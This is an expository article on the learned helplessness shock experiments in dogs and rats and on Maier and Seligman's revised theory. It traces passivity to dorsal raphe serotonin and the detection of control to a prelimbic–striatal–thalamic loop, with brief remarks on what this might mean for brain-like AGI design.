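# How the brain detects control over stress: the revised theory of learned helplessness and its meaning for brain-like AGI

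## The shock experiments and the theory they first produced

In the 1960s, psychologists gave the name "learned helplessness" to an animal's failure to escape electric shocks it could easily stop, after an earlier series of shocks it could not stop. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that the animal had learned that nothing it did made any difference, so it gave up trying. Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They now regard passivity as the unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive (painful or unpleasant) stimulation, and control as the thing an animal learns. The change matters for the design of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning algorithms and innate drives similar in kind to the brain's. Under the original theory, any capable learner could become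 helpless through bad experience, whereas the revised theory ties passivity and its remedy to particular circuits, which a designer could perhaps copy, alter or leave out.

Two brain regions recur in the newer work, most of it done on rats. Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, drive the passivity. The prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, helps detect control and sends the signal that quiets the raphe.

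### The dog experiments

Researchers discovered learned helplessness by accident. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, in *From Helplessness to Hope*, describe how Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, students in Richard Solomon's animal-learning laboratory, were testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger. The students first paired a signal with shock and then tried to teach the same dogs to escape shock, but many of the dogs never learned. Solomon's students avoided the problem by reversing the two phases, but Seligman and Maier wanted to know why the dogs had failed.

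Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, dropped the signal and studied the shocks alone. They strapped each dog into a cloth harness and gave it 6-milliampere shocks through electrodes on its hind feet. Nothing the dog did affected these shocks. A day later they put the dog in a shuttlebox, a chamber with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later shock came through the floor. The shock stopped when the dog jumped the barrier or when a minute had passed since the lights dimmed. Each dog had ten trials.

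Dogs with no earlier shocks yelped, ran about and got over the barrier, usually faster each time. Dogs from the harness began much the same way but typically soon fell silent and sat through the shock. Some of them jumped the barrier between trials, so they were physically able to clear it.

Overmier and Seligman also tested two simpler explanations. One was that the dogs had grown used to shock, in which case a stronger shock in the shuttlebox should have got them moving. But dogs failed about as often at 6.5 milliamperes as others had at 4.5. The other was that the dogs had learned a posture in the harness that dulled the pain and later interfered with jumping. To test this, the experimenters paralysed eight dogs with curare, kept them breathing with a respirator and shocked them. These dogs failed too, while eight others given curare without shock escaped normally.

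None of the shocked dogs could stop the shocks in the harness, so either the lack of control or the shock itself could have done the damage. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two with a yoked design, in which two subjects receive identical outcomes but only one controls them. (Maier and colleagues credit Overmier and Seligman with this comparison, but it came in this later paper.) The experiment had three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group could end each of 64 harness shocks by pressing a panel with the head; otherwise the shock stopped after 30 seconds. The yoked dogs had the same panels, but pressing did nothing, and they typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the harness. Twenty-four hours later, all three groups went into the shuttlebox.

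The table shows the results of both papers, with eight dogs in every group. A dog "failed throughout" if it never escaped (Overmier and Seligman) or failed on at least nine of the ten trials (Seligman and Maier).

| Experiment | Treatment before the shuttlebox | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overmier and Seligman | No shock | 2.0 | 1 |
| | 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 8.5 | 5 |
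| | 640 shocks of half a second | 6.9 | 4 |
| | 64 shocks of half a second | 5.3 | 3 |
| | 64 shocks of 5 seconds, stronger shock in the shuttlebox | 6.8 | 2 |
| | Curare, no shock | 1.6 | 0 |
| | Curare and 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 5.9 | 3 |
| Seligman and Maier | No shock | 2.3 | 1 |
| | Escapable shock | 2.6 | 0 |
| | Yoked, inescapable shock | 7.3 | 6 |

Dogs that could end the shocks did as well as dogs that had received none. Not every yoked dog became passive, however. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviewed about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds of them failed to learn to escape and one third behaved like untreated dogs, with nothing in between. About 5 per cent of several hundred unshocked dogs also failed. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before they reached the laboratory explained both the shocked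 dogs that learned and the unshocked dogs that failed.

### Contingency and the original hypothesis

Seligman and Maier then had to say what an inescapable shock could teach a dog. Learning theorists of the time described training mainly by how often an outcome follows an act. That figure alone cannot show whether the act does anything, because the outcome may come just as often without it. Contingency is the difference between the two probabilities:

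contingency = P(outcome given the act) − P(outcome without the act)

In the harness, for example, let the outcome be that the shock ends within the current second. For a dog in the escape group, a press ends the shock at once, so the probability of the outcome with a press is close to 1. Without a press the shock lasts 30 seconds, so the probability is about 1/30, or 0.03. The contingency is therefore about 0.97. The yoked dogs received 64 shocks totaling 226 seconds, so the chance that a shock ended in any given second averaged 64/226, or about 0.28. Pressing did not change that chance, so their contingency was 0.28 − 0.28 = 0.

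A yoked dog that kept track only of its own presses would find that more than a quarter of them were followed by relief. To discover that pressing is useless, it must also keep track of how often relief came in the seconds when it did not press. Behaviourist theories did not allow for this, because they held that an act grows stronger when a reward closely follows it, whatever happens the rest of the time. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, treat this as the basic break with behaviourism, because an animal that ignores what happens when it does not act cannot tell whether it caused an outcome or merely acted at the same time.

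A contingency below zero is also a form of control. If food comes only when a pigeon refrains from pecking, the contingency of pecking is −1, and the pigeon can get the food by not pecking. Maier and Seligman therefore called an outcome uncontrollable only when the two probabilities are equal for everything the animal does.

Shock at first makes any dog struggle. According to the 1967 hypothesis, the dog struggles because it expects struggling to make relief more likely. A yoked dog learns that the shock ends just as readily whatever it does, so it loses this expectation and struggles less. Shock in the shuttlebox reminds the dog of what it learned in the harness, so it does not try there either. Seligman and Maier added that the earlier learning may also keep the dog from recognizing a success. This fits the finding that about a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shock jumped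 the barrier once, escaped, and then went back to taking the shock.

The hypothesis also led to a treatment. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the response that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape. We would expect this result if the dogs held a false belief and needed evidence against it, but equally if they had been passive by default and were now learning control for the first time, so it does not favour either account.

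### Church's objection to yoked designs

The evidence that control matters comes from comparing escape dogs with yoked dogs. The psychologist Russell Church had criticized this kind of comparison in 1964, arguing that random differences between animals can produce a systematic difference between the groups. Costello applied the argument to helplessness research in 1978. Job restated Costello's version, arguing that if some animals are more sensitive than others to the events of the experiment, the yoked procedure alone may create the effect.

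The yoked group can fare worse even if control itself has no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the dogs have a sensitivity of 3 and end each shock after 2 seconds, while the other half have a sensitivity of 1 and end it after 6 seconds. If harm is sensitivity times duration, every dog in the escape group suffers 6 units, because the more sensitive dogs end the shock sooner. If the yoked dogs all receive the average duration of 4 seconds, the sensitive ones suffer 12 units and the others 4, for an average of 8, a third more than the escape group. If the sensitive dogs were slower to escape, the bias would run the other way.

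Seligman and Maier used averages like this. In later descriptions, each yoked dog receives the same shocks as one partner, but in 1967 each yoked shock lasted as long as the escape group's mean on that trial. Pairing each yoked dog with a random partner would not remove the bias, because the average in the example would still be 8.

In a 1976 footnote, Maier and Seligman replied that Church's objection concerned the yoked group as a control group, whereas in helplessness research it is the experimental group. The reply is weak because renaming the groups does not change the arithmetic.

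There are better reasons to think the bias is small here. Church's argument does not apply to the finding that inescapable shock impairs later escape, because Overmier and Seligman compared shocked dogs with unshocked ones, using fixed durations and no yoking. Their figures also suggest that the amount of shock mattered less than the bias would require. Dogs given 32 seconds of shock in total instead of 320 still failed 5.3 trials out of ten, although with eight dogs to a group this did not differ reliably from the unshocked dogs' 2.0. The escape dogs received far more than 32 seconds on average and failed no more than unshocked dogs, and it is hard to see how a favourable distribution of shock among them could explain that. Baratta and colleagues provide more direct evidence from rats. When they silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, rats still learned to end their shocks as fast as other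 rats but lost the protection. If Church's bias had produced the protection, it should have remained.

Seligman and Maier's selection of dogs raises a separate doubt. They dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn the panel press, but had no equivalent rule for the yoked group. To show that this was harmless, they tested one of the two in the shuttlebox, where it escaped normally. But they tested it 48 hours after the shocks, when the effect of inescapable shock has usually gone. Even if both dogs had stayed in and failed to escape, only two of ten dogs in the escape group would have failed, compared with six of eight in the yoked group.

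### What the hypothesis could not explain

That 48-hour limit was a problem for the theory. When Overmier and Seligman varied the delay between harness and shuttlebox, dogs tested after 24 hours failed on 57 of 80 trials, and dogs tested after 48 hours failed on only 18. Dogs tested after longer delays failed about as rarely. An animal that has learned that its actions are useless should not forget this in two days, especially since dogs remember other lessons about shock for much longer.

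The passivity did not always fade. Five of the six worst yoked dogs in Seligman and Maier's experiment still failed every trial a week later, but they had already spent a session failing in the same shuttlebox. Seligman and Maier suggested that the box itself had come to evoke an emotional state that would otherwise have passed. Repeated harness sessions also made the passivity last, and so did rearing dogs in cages where they controlled very little. In *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats*, Maier, Coon and colleagues found that rats' failure to escape also disappeared within 48 hours, although Maier and Seligman had still thought in 1976 that it did not fade in rats.

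The range of effects was as hard for the theory to explain as their duration. Rats that have received inescapable shock fight less, eat and drink less, sleep badly and avoid other rats. They acquire new fears more strongly and lose them more slowly, and they respond more to morphine. Rats that can end the same shocks show none of these changes. Expecting its efforts to fail would explain why a rat stops jumping a barrier, but does not obviously explain why it sleeps badly or responds more to morphine.

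Baratta and colleagues also point out that Maier and Seligman asked why inescapable shock does harm but never asked why escapable shock does none. They assumed that escapable shock lacked whatever made inescapable shock harmful. Researchers in 1967 knew of hardly any lasting behavioural effects of shock, so there seemed to be nothing for control to prevent. But the 1967 result fits equally well with the idea that shock by itself causes passivity and control actively cancels it. On either account, the yoked dogs would fail to escape and the other two groups would succeed.

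Thomas Minor, Nancy Dess and Bruce Overmier proposed this reversal in 1991, in a chapter called *Inverting the Traditional View of "Learned Helplessness"*. Overmier had run the first dog experiments with Seligman. Maier and Seligman set out their own version 25 years later, by then with evidence from the rat brain. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) still use the older wording in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*. They name the dorsal raphe and the prefrontal cortex, as Maier and Seligman do, but write that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control may lead to learned helplessness.

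## How prolonged shock produces passivity without learning

If passivity is not learned, a long series of shocks must make an animal fail to escape the next day without the animal learning that its actions are useless. Maier and Seligman propose that passivity is the "default" response and that this effect of shock depends on serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe. Most of the evidence comes from Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder, and nearly all of it is from male rats.

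### The rat procedure

The laboratory adapted the 1967 dog experiment for rats. Each rat sits in a small box with a wheel on the front wall, and its tail sticks out the back with electrodes attached. Rats in the escape group can end each shock by turning the wheel with their front paws. Each of them has a yoked partner whose shocks start and stop at the same moments but whose wheel has no effect. A third group sits in the boxes and receives no shocks.

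*Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* (Dolzani, Baratta and colleagues, 2016) describes a session of 100 shocks, on average 90 seconds apart, that lasts about two hours. The current rises from 1.0 milliampere to 1.3 and then 1.6. At first, a quarter-turn of the wheel ends the shock. The required turn grows as the rat succeeds, which keeps a skilled rat from shortening its shocks to almost nothing. If the rat has not met the requirement after 30 seconds, the shock stops by itself and the next one is easier to end.

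Shock suits this purpose because an experimenter can start and stop it instantly, and because rats learn to turn the wheel within minutes. Confinement or defeat by another rat would be closer to the stresses rats ordinarily face, but Baratta and colleagues see no obvious way to let one rat control such an event while its partner experiences exactly the same thing.

Researchers test the animals later, in a different place. Some tests use a shuttlebox, as with the dogs. Others measure anxiety by putting a juvenile male in with the adult for a few minutes and timing how long the adult sniffs, grooms or pins it. The score is this time as a percentage of the same adult's time before the shocks.

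### What excites the raphe

Maier's group looked to the raphe because inescapable shock had two kinds of effects, weakening fight or flight and strengthening fear. Neuroscientists already knew that serotonin from the raphe strengthens fear in the amygdala and inhibits escape in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organizes flight. The raphe also projects to the dorsal striatum, which animals need to learn acts such as jumping a barrier. This nucleus of some 30,000 neurons, about 35 per cent of which make serotonin, could therefore produce the wide range of effects that were hard to explain with the 1967 hypothesis.

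The first measurements supported this idea. Neurons make a protein called Fos when they have been strongly active, and serotonin neurons in the middle and rear of the raphe contained much more of it after inescapable shock than after escapable shock. Serotonin levels in the raphe and its target regions rose only in the yoked rats.

There are two ways to account for this difference. Inescapable shock might excite the raphe more, as we would expect if lack of control were the harmful ingredient. Or both kinds of shock might excite it equally, while something in the escape rats holds it down. Three of the raphe's known sources of excitation matter during stress:

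- the lateral habenula, a small structure that responds to punishment and missing rewards, and which releases glutamate
- the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of norepinephrine
- the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which lies near the amygdala and releases corticotropin-releasing hormone

Each of these inputs contributes to the effects of inescapable shock. For example, blocking one type of norepinephrine receptor in the raphe prevents both the failure to escape and the exaggerated fear. But according to Baratta and colleagues, none of these inputs is more active when the shock is inescapable than when it is escapable.

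Dolzani and colleagues tested the habenula most closely. They used a virus to make habenula neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that green light from an implanted optical fibre silenced the neurons. Control rats received the same light but a virus without that protein. The light was on only during the shocks, all of which were inescapable, for 500 seconds in total. Each group had 10 or 11 rats.

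A day later, shocked control rats scored about 45 percentage points lower on the social test than unshocked rats (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 59). For rats whose habenula was silenced with light during the shocks, the gap was about 6 points (−8 to 20, which includes zero). In 15 other rats, the researchers measured serotonin in the amygdala. During the shocks, it rose steeply in the control rats and hardly at all in the rats with a silenced habenula. When the rats met a juvenile the next day, it rose again in the control rats but not in the others, although the light was off for both groups.

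To compare escapable with inescapable shock, Dolzani and colleagues injected the raphe with a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres and marks the habenula neurons projecting there. They counted how many of the marked neurons contained Fos, with 12 rats in each group. In the habenula's medial division, the share was about 15 percentage points higher in escape rats than in unshocked rats, and about 12 points higher in yoked rats than in unshocked rats. The confidence interval for the difference between escape and yoked rats allows the yoked share to be at most 4 points higher. But Fos is a crude measure that does not show how long a neuron fired or in what pattern, so the study could have missed a difference in timing.

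Researchers also dispute whether the habenula excites the raphe at all. Nakamura (2013), in *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior*, lists many experiments in which stimulating the habenula suppressed serotonin neurons, apparently through an inhibitory relay in the midbrain. Dolzani and colleagues reply that the relay receives its input mostly from the lateral division of the habenula, whereas shock mainly activated the medial division, which projects directly to the raphe. Their stronger argument is that silencing the habenula lowered serotonin in the amygdala, when it should have raised it if the habenula had been inhibiting the raphe. The source of that serotonin is somewhat uncertain, because the neighbouring median raphe also supplies the amygdala.

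### How the raphe becomes oversensitive

Serotonin neurons have receptors for their own transmitter, called 5-HT1A autoreceptors. When serotonin builds up around a neuron, it binds to these receptors and the neuron fires less. During inescapable shock, serotonin in the raphe stays high for so long that the autoreceptors desensitize, responding less to the same amount of serotonin. For several days afterward, serotonin inhibits the neurons less than it normally would.

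A simple invented model shows how desensitization increases serotonin release. Let release r equal the excitation D minus a feedback term b × r, so that r = D / (1 + b). With D = 8 and b = 3, release is 2. If desensitization lowers b to 1, release rises to 4, and it would double for any other value of D too. In real rats, five minutes with a juvenile is enough to make a previously shocked animal release large amounts of serotonin in the raphe's target regions.

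Baratta and colleagues think this excess release during the later test is the immediate cause of the changed behaviour. When a rat receives a new shock in the shuttlebox while its raphe is oversensitive, serotonin floods the periaqueductal gray, where it inhibits escape, and the dorsal striatum, which the rat needs to learn the new response. Excess serotonin in the amygdala also makes the rat more fearful.

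This rat's sensitization depends on how much serotonin the raphe released and for how long, so it can occur without any comparison of the two probabilities that define contingency. It contains no information about what the rat did or whether it worked. Some psychologists would still call any such sensitization a simple form of learning, because experience has changed the rat.

### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

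If the raphe produces passivity, interfering with it should prevent passivity, and activating it without shock should cause passivity. The table lists the main tests, all from Baratta and colleagues' review except the habenula experiment.

| Intervention | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion of the dorsal raphe | Permanent | Inescapable shock no longer has its later effects |
| Suppression of raphe serotonin neurons | During inescapable shock | Later effects absent |
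| Suppression of raphe serotonin neurons | Only during the later test | Effects absent |
| Destruction of serotonin terminals in target regions | Permanent | Effects absent |
| Blockade of 5-HT2C serotonin receptors | During the later test | Effects absent |
| Silencing of the lateral habenula (Dolzani and colleagues) | Only while each shock is on | No loss of social investigation, little serotonin release in the amygdala |
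| Drug activation of raphe serotonin neurons | No shock at all | Same behavioural effects as inescapable shock |

Lesioning the raphe is the weakest of these tests, because it destroys every cell there, and about two thirds of them do not make serotonin. The experiments on serotonin terminals and receptors are more specific.

Suppressing the raphe only during the later test is more informative. Those rats had received all the inescapable shocks with a working raphe, so they had every opportunity to learn that turning the wheel was useless, yet they behaved normally in the test. A defender of the 1967 hypothesis could answer that the rats had learned this, and that such learning produces passivity through the raphe. Suppressing the raphe would then prevent the passivity without removing what the rats had learned.

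That answer does not explain the drug experiment. Rats that received the drug and no shock had no failed attempts to learn from, yet they behaved like rats that had received inescapable shock. So animals can become passive without learning that their acts are useless. The experiment did not test whether inescapable shock also teaches them this, but there is separate evidence that it can.

### Why the effect fades

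Desensitized 5-HT1A receptors recover within a few days. This recovery explains the 48-hour limit that was a problem for the original theory. It also predicts that the other effects controlled by the raphe should fade over the same period, and Baratta and colleagues report that sensitization lasts as long as the behavioural effects do.

Receptor sensitization does not explain why some yoked dogs still failed every trial a week later. By then, the sensitization from the harness, and any from their first shuttlebox session, should have worn off. These dogs may have learned to fear the box while their raphe was oversensitive, but nobody measured serotonin in them.

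### What control does not change

Perhaps a shock that a rat can end is simply less unpleasant, and so does less of everything. If so, control should reduce all the effects of shock. In male rats it does not. Baratta and colleagues list several effects that are just as large after escapable shock as after inescapable shock:

- The stress-hormone response of the hypothalamus, pituitary and adrenal glands reaches the same height and follows the same time course.
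- Activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart and other organs, rises to the same extent.
- Many immune responses are the same, both in the brain and in the rest of the body.
- Rats lose the same amount of their preference for sugar water over plain water.
- They run less each day in an exercise wheel.
- They react more strongly to innate threats such as the smell of a predator.

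Any one of these measures could have reached its limit and hidden a real difference, but probably not all of them did, since they range from hormones to voluntary running. More plausibly, both groups go through the same stress, and control changes only how particular circuits respond to it. Control prevents the effects that depend on those circuits, above all the raphe.

This also limits what the rat work can show about depression. Loss of pleasure is a core symptom of depression, and researchers measure it in rats by their preference for sugar, which control over the shock does not protect. *The role of prior stressor controllability and the dorsal raphé nucleus* (2008), which compared sugar preference with social exploration, describes the state that raphe serotonin produces as generalized anxiety.

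### What "default" means

Passivity is the "default" response to prolonged and intense shock, but animals struggle first, without having to learn to. The dogs struggled when shock first came, and rats in the wheel box soon turn the wheel. If they did not, they could never discover that turning it ends the shock.

These experiments use very large amounts of shock. A yoked rat receives up to 100 shocks of increasing strength in one session, and in dogs, a tenth of the usual harness shock had no reliable effect. So the claim is about animals after severe stress that nothing counteracts. It does not imply that an animal becomes passive after one failure or a mild but lengthy frustration.

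Even severe stress does not make a rat passive at once. When Maier's group silenced the prefrontal cortex in escape rats, the raphe was as active as in yoked rats. Yet the escape rats kept turning the wheel and became passive only at the later test. High serotonin activity therefore impairs a rat's response to a new threat once the neurons have become oversensitive, rather than simply stopping it from moving.

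### When serotonin neurons promote escape

Other laboratories have directly stimulated or silenced raphe serotonin neurons and often found effects that do not fit a simple link between serotonin and passivity.

In *Intense Threat Switches Dorsal Raphe Serotonin Neurons to a Paradoxical Operational Mode*, Seo, Guru and colleagues (2019) stimulated dorsal raphe serotonin neurons in mice in environments with different levels of threat. Under low and moderate threat, stimulation suppressed movement, as we would expect from Maier's account. Under high threat, it made the mice try to escape. The relation between the neurons' own activity and the mice's movements also reversed under high threat. Seo and colleagues conclude that the raphe switches between operating modes depending on the environment.

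This result fits poorly with the revised theory, because shock in a shuttlebox is surely a high threat. Extra serotonin should therefore help a rat escape, but in rats with an oversensitive raphe it hinders escape.

Nishitani, Nagayasu and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of dorsal raphe serotonergic neurons modulates active coping to inescapable stress*, found a similar conflict in a different test. They put rats in an inescapable cylinder of water for ten minutes and measured how long each stayed immobile. Rats whose serotonin neurons were activated with light were immobile for 365 seconds, against 443 seconds for control rats. When mice were hung by the tail for six minutes, the stimulated mice were immobile for 129 seconds and the control mice for 174. The effect disappeared when the light went off. Stimulated mice also covered less ground than control mice in an open arena (37 metres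 against 52), so general restlessness does not explain the effect.

Suppressing the same serotonin neurons did not change immobility in either species, but it did make rats more anxious on one test. They spent 37 seconds on the exposed arms of a raised maze, while control rats spent 94. This is the opposite of what Maier's account implies, since it links anxiety to too much serotonin.

The effect also varies with the task. *Serotonergic Modulation of Locomotor Activity From Basal Vertebrates to Mammals* describes work by Correia and colleagues, in which stimulating serotonin neurons stopped mice in an open arena but not mice running along a brightly lit track with water at both ends. Fifteen minutes of stimulation a day for three weeks made mice faster. Not all studies of threat agree with Seo and colleagues. *A retinoraphe projection regulates serotonergic activity and looming-evoked defensive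 behaviour* (Huang, 2017) reports that activating the serotonin neurons impaired animals' defensive reaction to a looming shape overhead. This is closer to what Maier's group sees after inescapable shock.

Baratta and colleagues argue that such discrepancies may arise because different procedures produce different phenomena through different neural processes. They count a study as evidence about control only if it compares identical stressors with and without control. The water cylinder and the tail test have no controllable version, so by this rule they provide little evidence about why escapable and inescapable shock differ. This reply is fair up to a point, but the experiment in which a drug activated the raphe without shock had no controllable version either, and Baratta and colleagues rely on it to show that raphe activity is sufficient for passivity. If that experiment supports a general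 claim about serotonin and passivity, the results with light must be accepted as evidence against the claim.

The findings may still be compatible, because the animals were in different states. The Nishitani and Seo groups stimulated the neurons while the threat was present and recorded the animals' immediate behavior. Maier's group tested animals a day after prolonged shock, when their autoreceptors were weakened. Maier's group also locates the effect in the middle and rear of the raphe, and light delivered to the nucleus may not reach the same neurons in the same proportions. Settling the question would require stimulating those neurons in rats during shuttlebox shock, with and without inescapable shock the day before.

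Newer work suggests that groups of raphe neurons differ. In monkeys, Nakamura found that some raphe neurons fired most for large rewards and others for small ones. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, review evidence that distinct groups of raphe neurons, with separate connections to and from the habenula, regulate stress-related behaviour differently. The tests in shocked rats support the claim that, after prolonged inescapable shock, an oversensitive raphe produces the failure to escape and the heightened fear. Given the differences between groups of raphe neurons, the claim that serotonin causes passivity is too broad.

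## How the brain registers that an act works

Maier's group argues that the raphe cannot detect whether turning the wheel ends the shock. They propose that this is done by a loop through the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum (the inner part of the dorsal striatum) and the mediodorsal thalamus (a relay nucleus deep in the brain). Other researchers had already linked these regions to learning which acts produce food. The evidence that the loop also registers which acts end a shock comes from a few experiments in male rats and a harder test in females, which control their shocks as skilfully as males but gain no protection.

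### Why the raphe cannot compute contingency

To compute whether the shock's end depends on wheel-turning, a brain structure needs signals about the rat's movements and about when the shock starts and ends. Baratta and colleagues point out that the raphe lacks this input from the motor and body-sense systems. They also doubt that such a small nucleus has room for the circuitry.

The raphe's lack of input about movement is a better argument that it cannot detect control than its small number of neurons. Tracking two probabilities may not take many neurons, but no circuit can track movements it receives no signal about. The regions that excite the raphe during stress do not seem to supply this information indirectly either, because they excite it equally whether or not the rat can end the shock.

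In rats that can escape the shock, serotonin rises early in the session and later falls back to its starting level. We would expect this if the raphe responds to shock itself and another region later inhibits it. Maier's group turned to the medial prefrontal cortex because earlier research had found that learning about contingency depends largely on the cortex, and because nearly all direct fibres from the cortex to the raphe start in the medial prefrontal part.

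### Two ways to learn the same act

A rat can learn to press a lever for food in two ways, and the pressing alone does not show which one it has used. The goal-directed system stores the relation between an act and its outcome, here that pressing produces food. The habit system stores a link between a situation and an act, so seeing the lever triggers a press. Food strengthens this link during training but does not become part of it, so the habit system holds no information about what pressing achieves.

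Psychologists use two tests to tell the systems apart. In the first, they devalue the outcome after training, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and then give it the lever again. A rat that presses because it expects food now presses less, while a rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing as before.

In the second test, the experimenter degrades the contingency by giving the rat food it has not worked for. Suppose a pellet follows half of all presses and never comes otherwise. The contingency is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The experimenter then adds free pellets until one is just as likely to come without a press as with one. The contingency is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although a press brings food as often as before. A goal-directed rat slows down, but a habitual rat does not, because the habit system never compares the two probabilities.

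| | Goal-directed system | Habit system |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | The act causes the outcome | This situation calls for this act |
| When the outcome loses its value | The animal acts less | The animal carries on |
| When the contingency falls to zero | The animal acts less | The animal carries on |
| When the surroundings change | The learning still applies | The act tends not to appear |
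| Demand on attention and working memory | High | Low |
| Part of the dorsal striatum | Dorsomedial | Dorsolateral |

Animals usually learn a new task with the goal-directed system and shift to habit as they practise. According to Baratta and colleagues, the shift can come early, and some learning is habitual from the start. The shift also depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, where every tenth press might earn a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food, so it keeps getting evidence that pressing works. On an interval schedule, a press earns a pellet only after some time has passed since the last pellet, so pressing faster gains almost nothing, which encourages habit.

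Giovanniello, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that chronic stress also made mice of both sexes more likely to form habits. The stress weakened a pathway from the amygdala to the dorsomedial striatum. Rewarding events activated this pathway, and it helped the mice learn which act leads to which outcome.

A rat in the wheel box can end the shock using either its goal-directed system or its habit system. But if the signal that quiets the raphe comes from the goal-directed system, a rat that turns the wheel out of habit should end its shocks just as fast and still suffer the full after-effects. This prediction distinguishes the loop theory from the simpler idea that ending the shock itself protects the animal.

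### The loop

According to Baratta and colleagues, neurons in the prelimbic cortex project to the dorsomedial striatum, and together the two regions detect that turning the wheel ends the shock. The striatum influences the mediodorsal thalamus, which sends excitatory fibres back to the prelimbic cortex. There, the signal reaches other neurons that project to the raphe, where they excite local inhibitory cells that quiet the serotonin neurons.

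The account depends on the thalamus because the prelimbic neurons that project to the striatum and those that project to the raphe are different cells. They are intermixed in the same deep layer of the cortex, but activity in the first group does not by itself activate the second. Recent tracing work found that a single neuron of the mediodorsal thalamus contacts a very large number of cells in that layer. The same thalamic neurons could therefore take part in the loop and drive the cells that project to the raphe.

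Maier's group tested one part of this idea by activating the mediodorsal thalamus chemogenetically, which means giving neurons an artificial receptor and switching them on with a drug that acts on it. Afterwards, the prelimbic neurons that project to the raphe contained Fos, a protein that marks recent strong activity.

So the thalamus can drive these cells, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so when a rat ends a shock, or whether the signal depends on contingency. Artificially driving a whole thalamic nucleus would probably excite many cortical cells, whatever information the nucleus normally carries. Baratta and colleagues say only that the result suggests a functional link. A more informative test would be to silence the same thalamic neurons while rats control their shocks and see whether serotonin stays high.

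Control may also affect the raphe through a route that bypasses the cortex. Kim (2014), in *The Posterior Dorsal Medial Striatum and the Effects of Controllability during Stress*, suggested that the striatum might act through the globus pallidus, one of its main targets, to reduce activity in the lateral habenula. Control would then remove excitation from the raphe instead of adding inhibition. But the habenula appears to be equally active during escapable and inescapable shock, which is hard to reconcile with this proposal.

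### Blocking the dorsomedial striatum

*Control over a stressor involves the posterior dorsal striatum* (Amat, Christianson and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct test of the loop during shock. The researchers first measured Fos in rats that had received escapable or yoked inescapable shock. Escapable shock produced a large increase in Fos in the dorsomedial striatum, and inescapable shock did not. In the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habit, escapable shock did not increase Fos more than inescapable shock did.

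Movement might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The escape rats spent the session turning a wheel, while the yoked rats' wheels were locked, according to Kim's description of the procedure. But the dorsolateral striatum also helps produce practised movements. If movement alone explained the difference, that region should have been more active in the escape rats too, and it was not.

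Amat and colleagues then blocked NMDA receptors in one or the other part of the striatum. Neurons use these glutamate receptors to strengthen their connections, so blocking them interferes with new learning there. Kim, a co-author of the paper, described the experiments in her undergraduate thesis from the same laboratory. About five minutes before the shocks, the experimenters injected half a microlitre of the blocking drug AP5 into both sides of the dorsomedial or dorsolateral striatum. The rats, all male, then received 100 shocks over about 100 minutes. The experimenters measured serotonin in fluid that a fine probe collected from the raphe every 20 minutes.

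Rats given AP5 in either region turned the wheel to escape as quickly as rats given a salt solution. With AP5 in the dorsolateral striatum, serotonin rose at first and then fell, as it normally does in escape rats, but with AP5 in the dorsomedial striatum it stayed high, as it does in yoked rats. The groups' serotonin levels diverged about 40 minutes into the session and stayed different until sampling ended.

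A day later, Kim put each rat with a juvenile for three minutes. Escape rats given AP5 in the dorsomedial striatum explored the juvenile about as little as yoked rats did. Escape rats given AP5 in the dorsolateral striatum behaved like rats that had never received shocks.

The timing fits the theory loosely. Rats become skilled at turning the wheel within minutes, but the raphe took much longer to quieten. Working out that turning causes the shock to end may take more evidence than learning to turn. However, samples were taken only every 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot show when the rats detected control, and the delay may only reflect the time serotonin took to clear.

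Two weaknesses in the thesis data matter more. The serotonin curves for ordinary escape and yoked rats came from an experiment that Amat's group published in 2005, so the thesis did not compare its injected rats with normal rats side by side. It did compare the two injection sites side by side, and that comparison was reliable, but it included only 17 rats in total.

The shuttlebox test failed. In each group some rats escaped and others did not, and the groups did not differ. Kim suspected that the cause was either a new shuttlebox, which detected crossings with a light beam, or paw sores that had not healed within a day. The experiment therefore shows that the dorsomedial striatum is necessary for control to prevent high serotonin and social avoidance, but not that it is necessary for control to prevent failure to escape, the effect that gave learned helplessness its name.

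The most important finding is that the rats kept escaping, as rats with a silenced medial prefrontal cortex do. In both experiments the rats had as much control as ever but lost the protection, so objective control is not enough to protect them. Baratta and colleagues infer that the habit system took over the wheel-turning, and that control protects a rat only when the goal-directed system has learned the act. If they are right, rats with both parts of the striatum blocked should have trouble learning to turn the wheel at all.

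### Female rats

Maier and Baratta's group found that control over shock did not protect female rats. After escapable shock, females showed the same exaggerated fear, social avoidance and failure in the shuttlebox as after inescapable shock. Control did not limit serotonin in the raphe, and the prelimbic neurons that project there were no more active during escapable shock than during inescapable shock.

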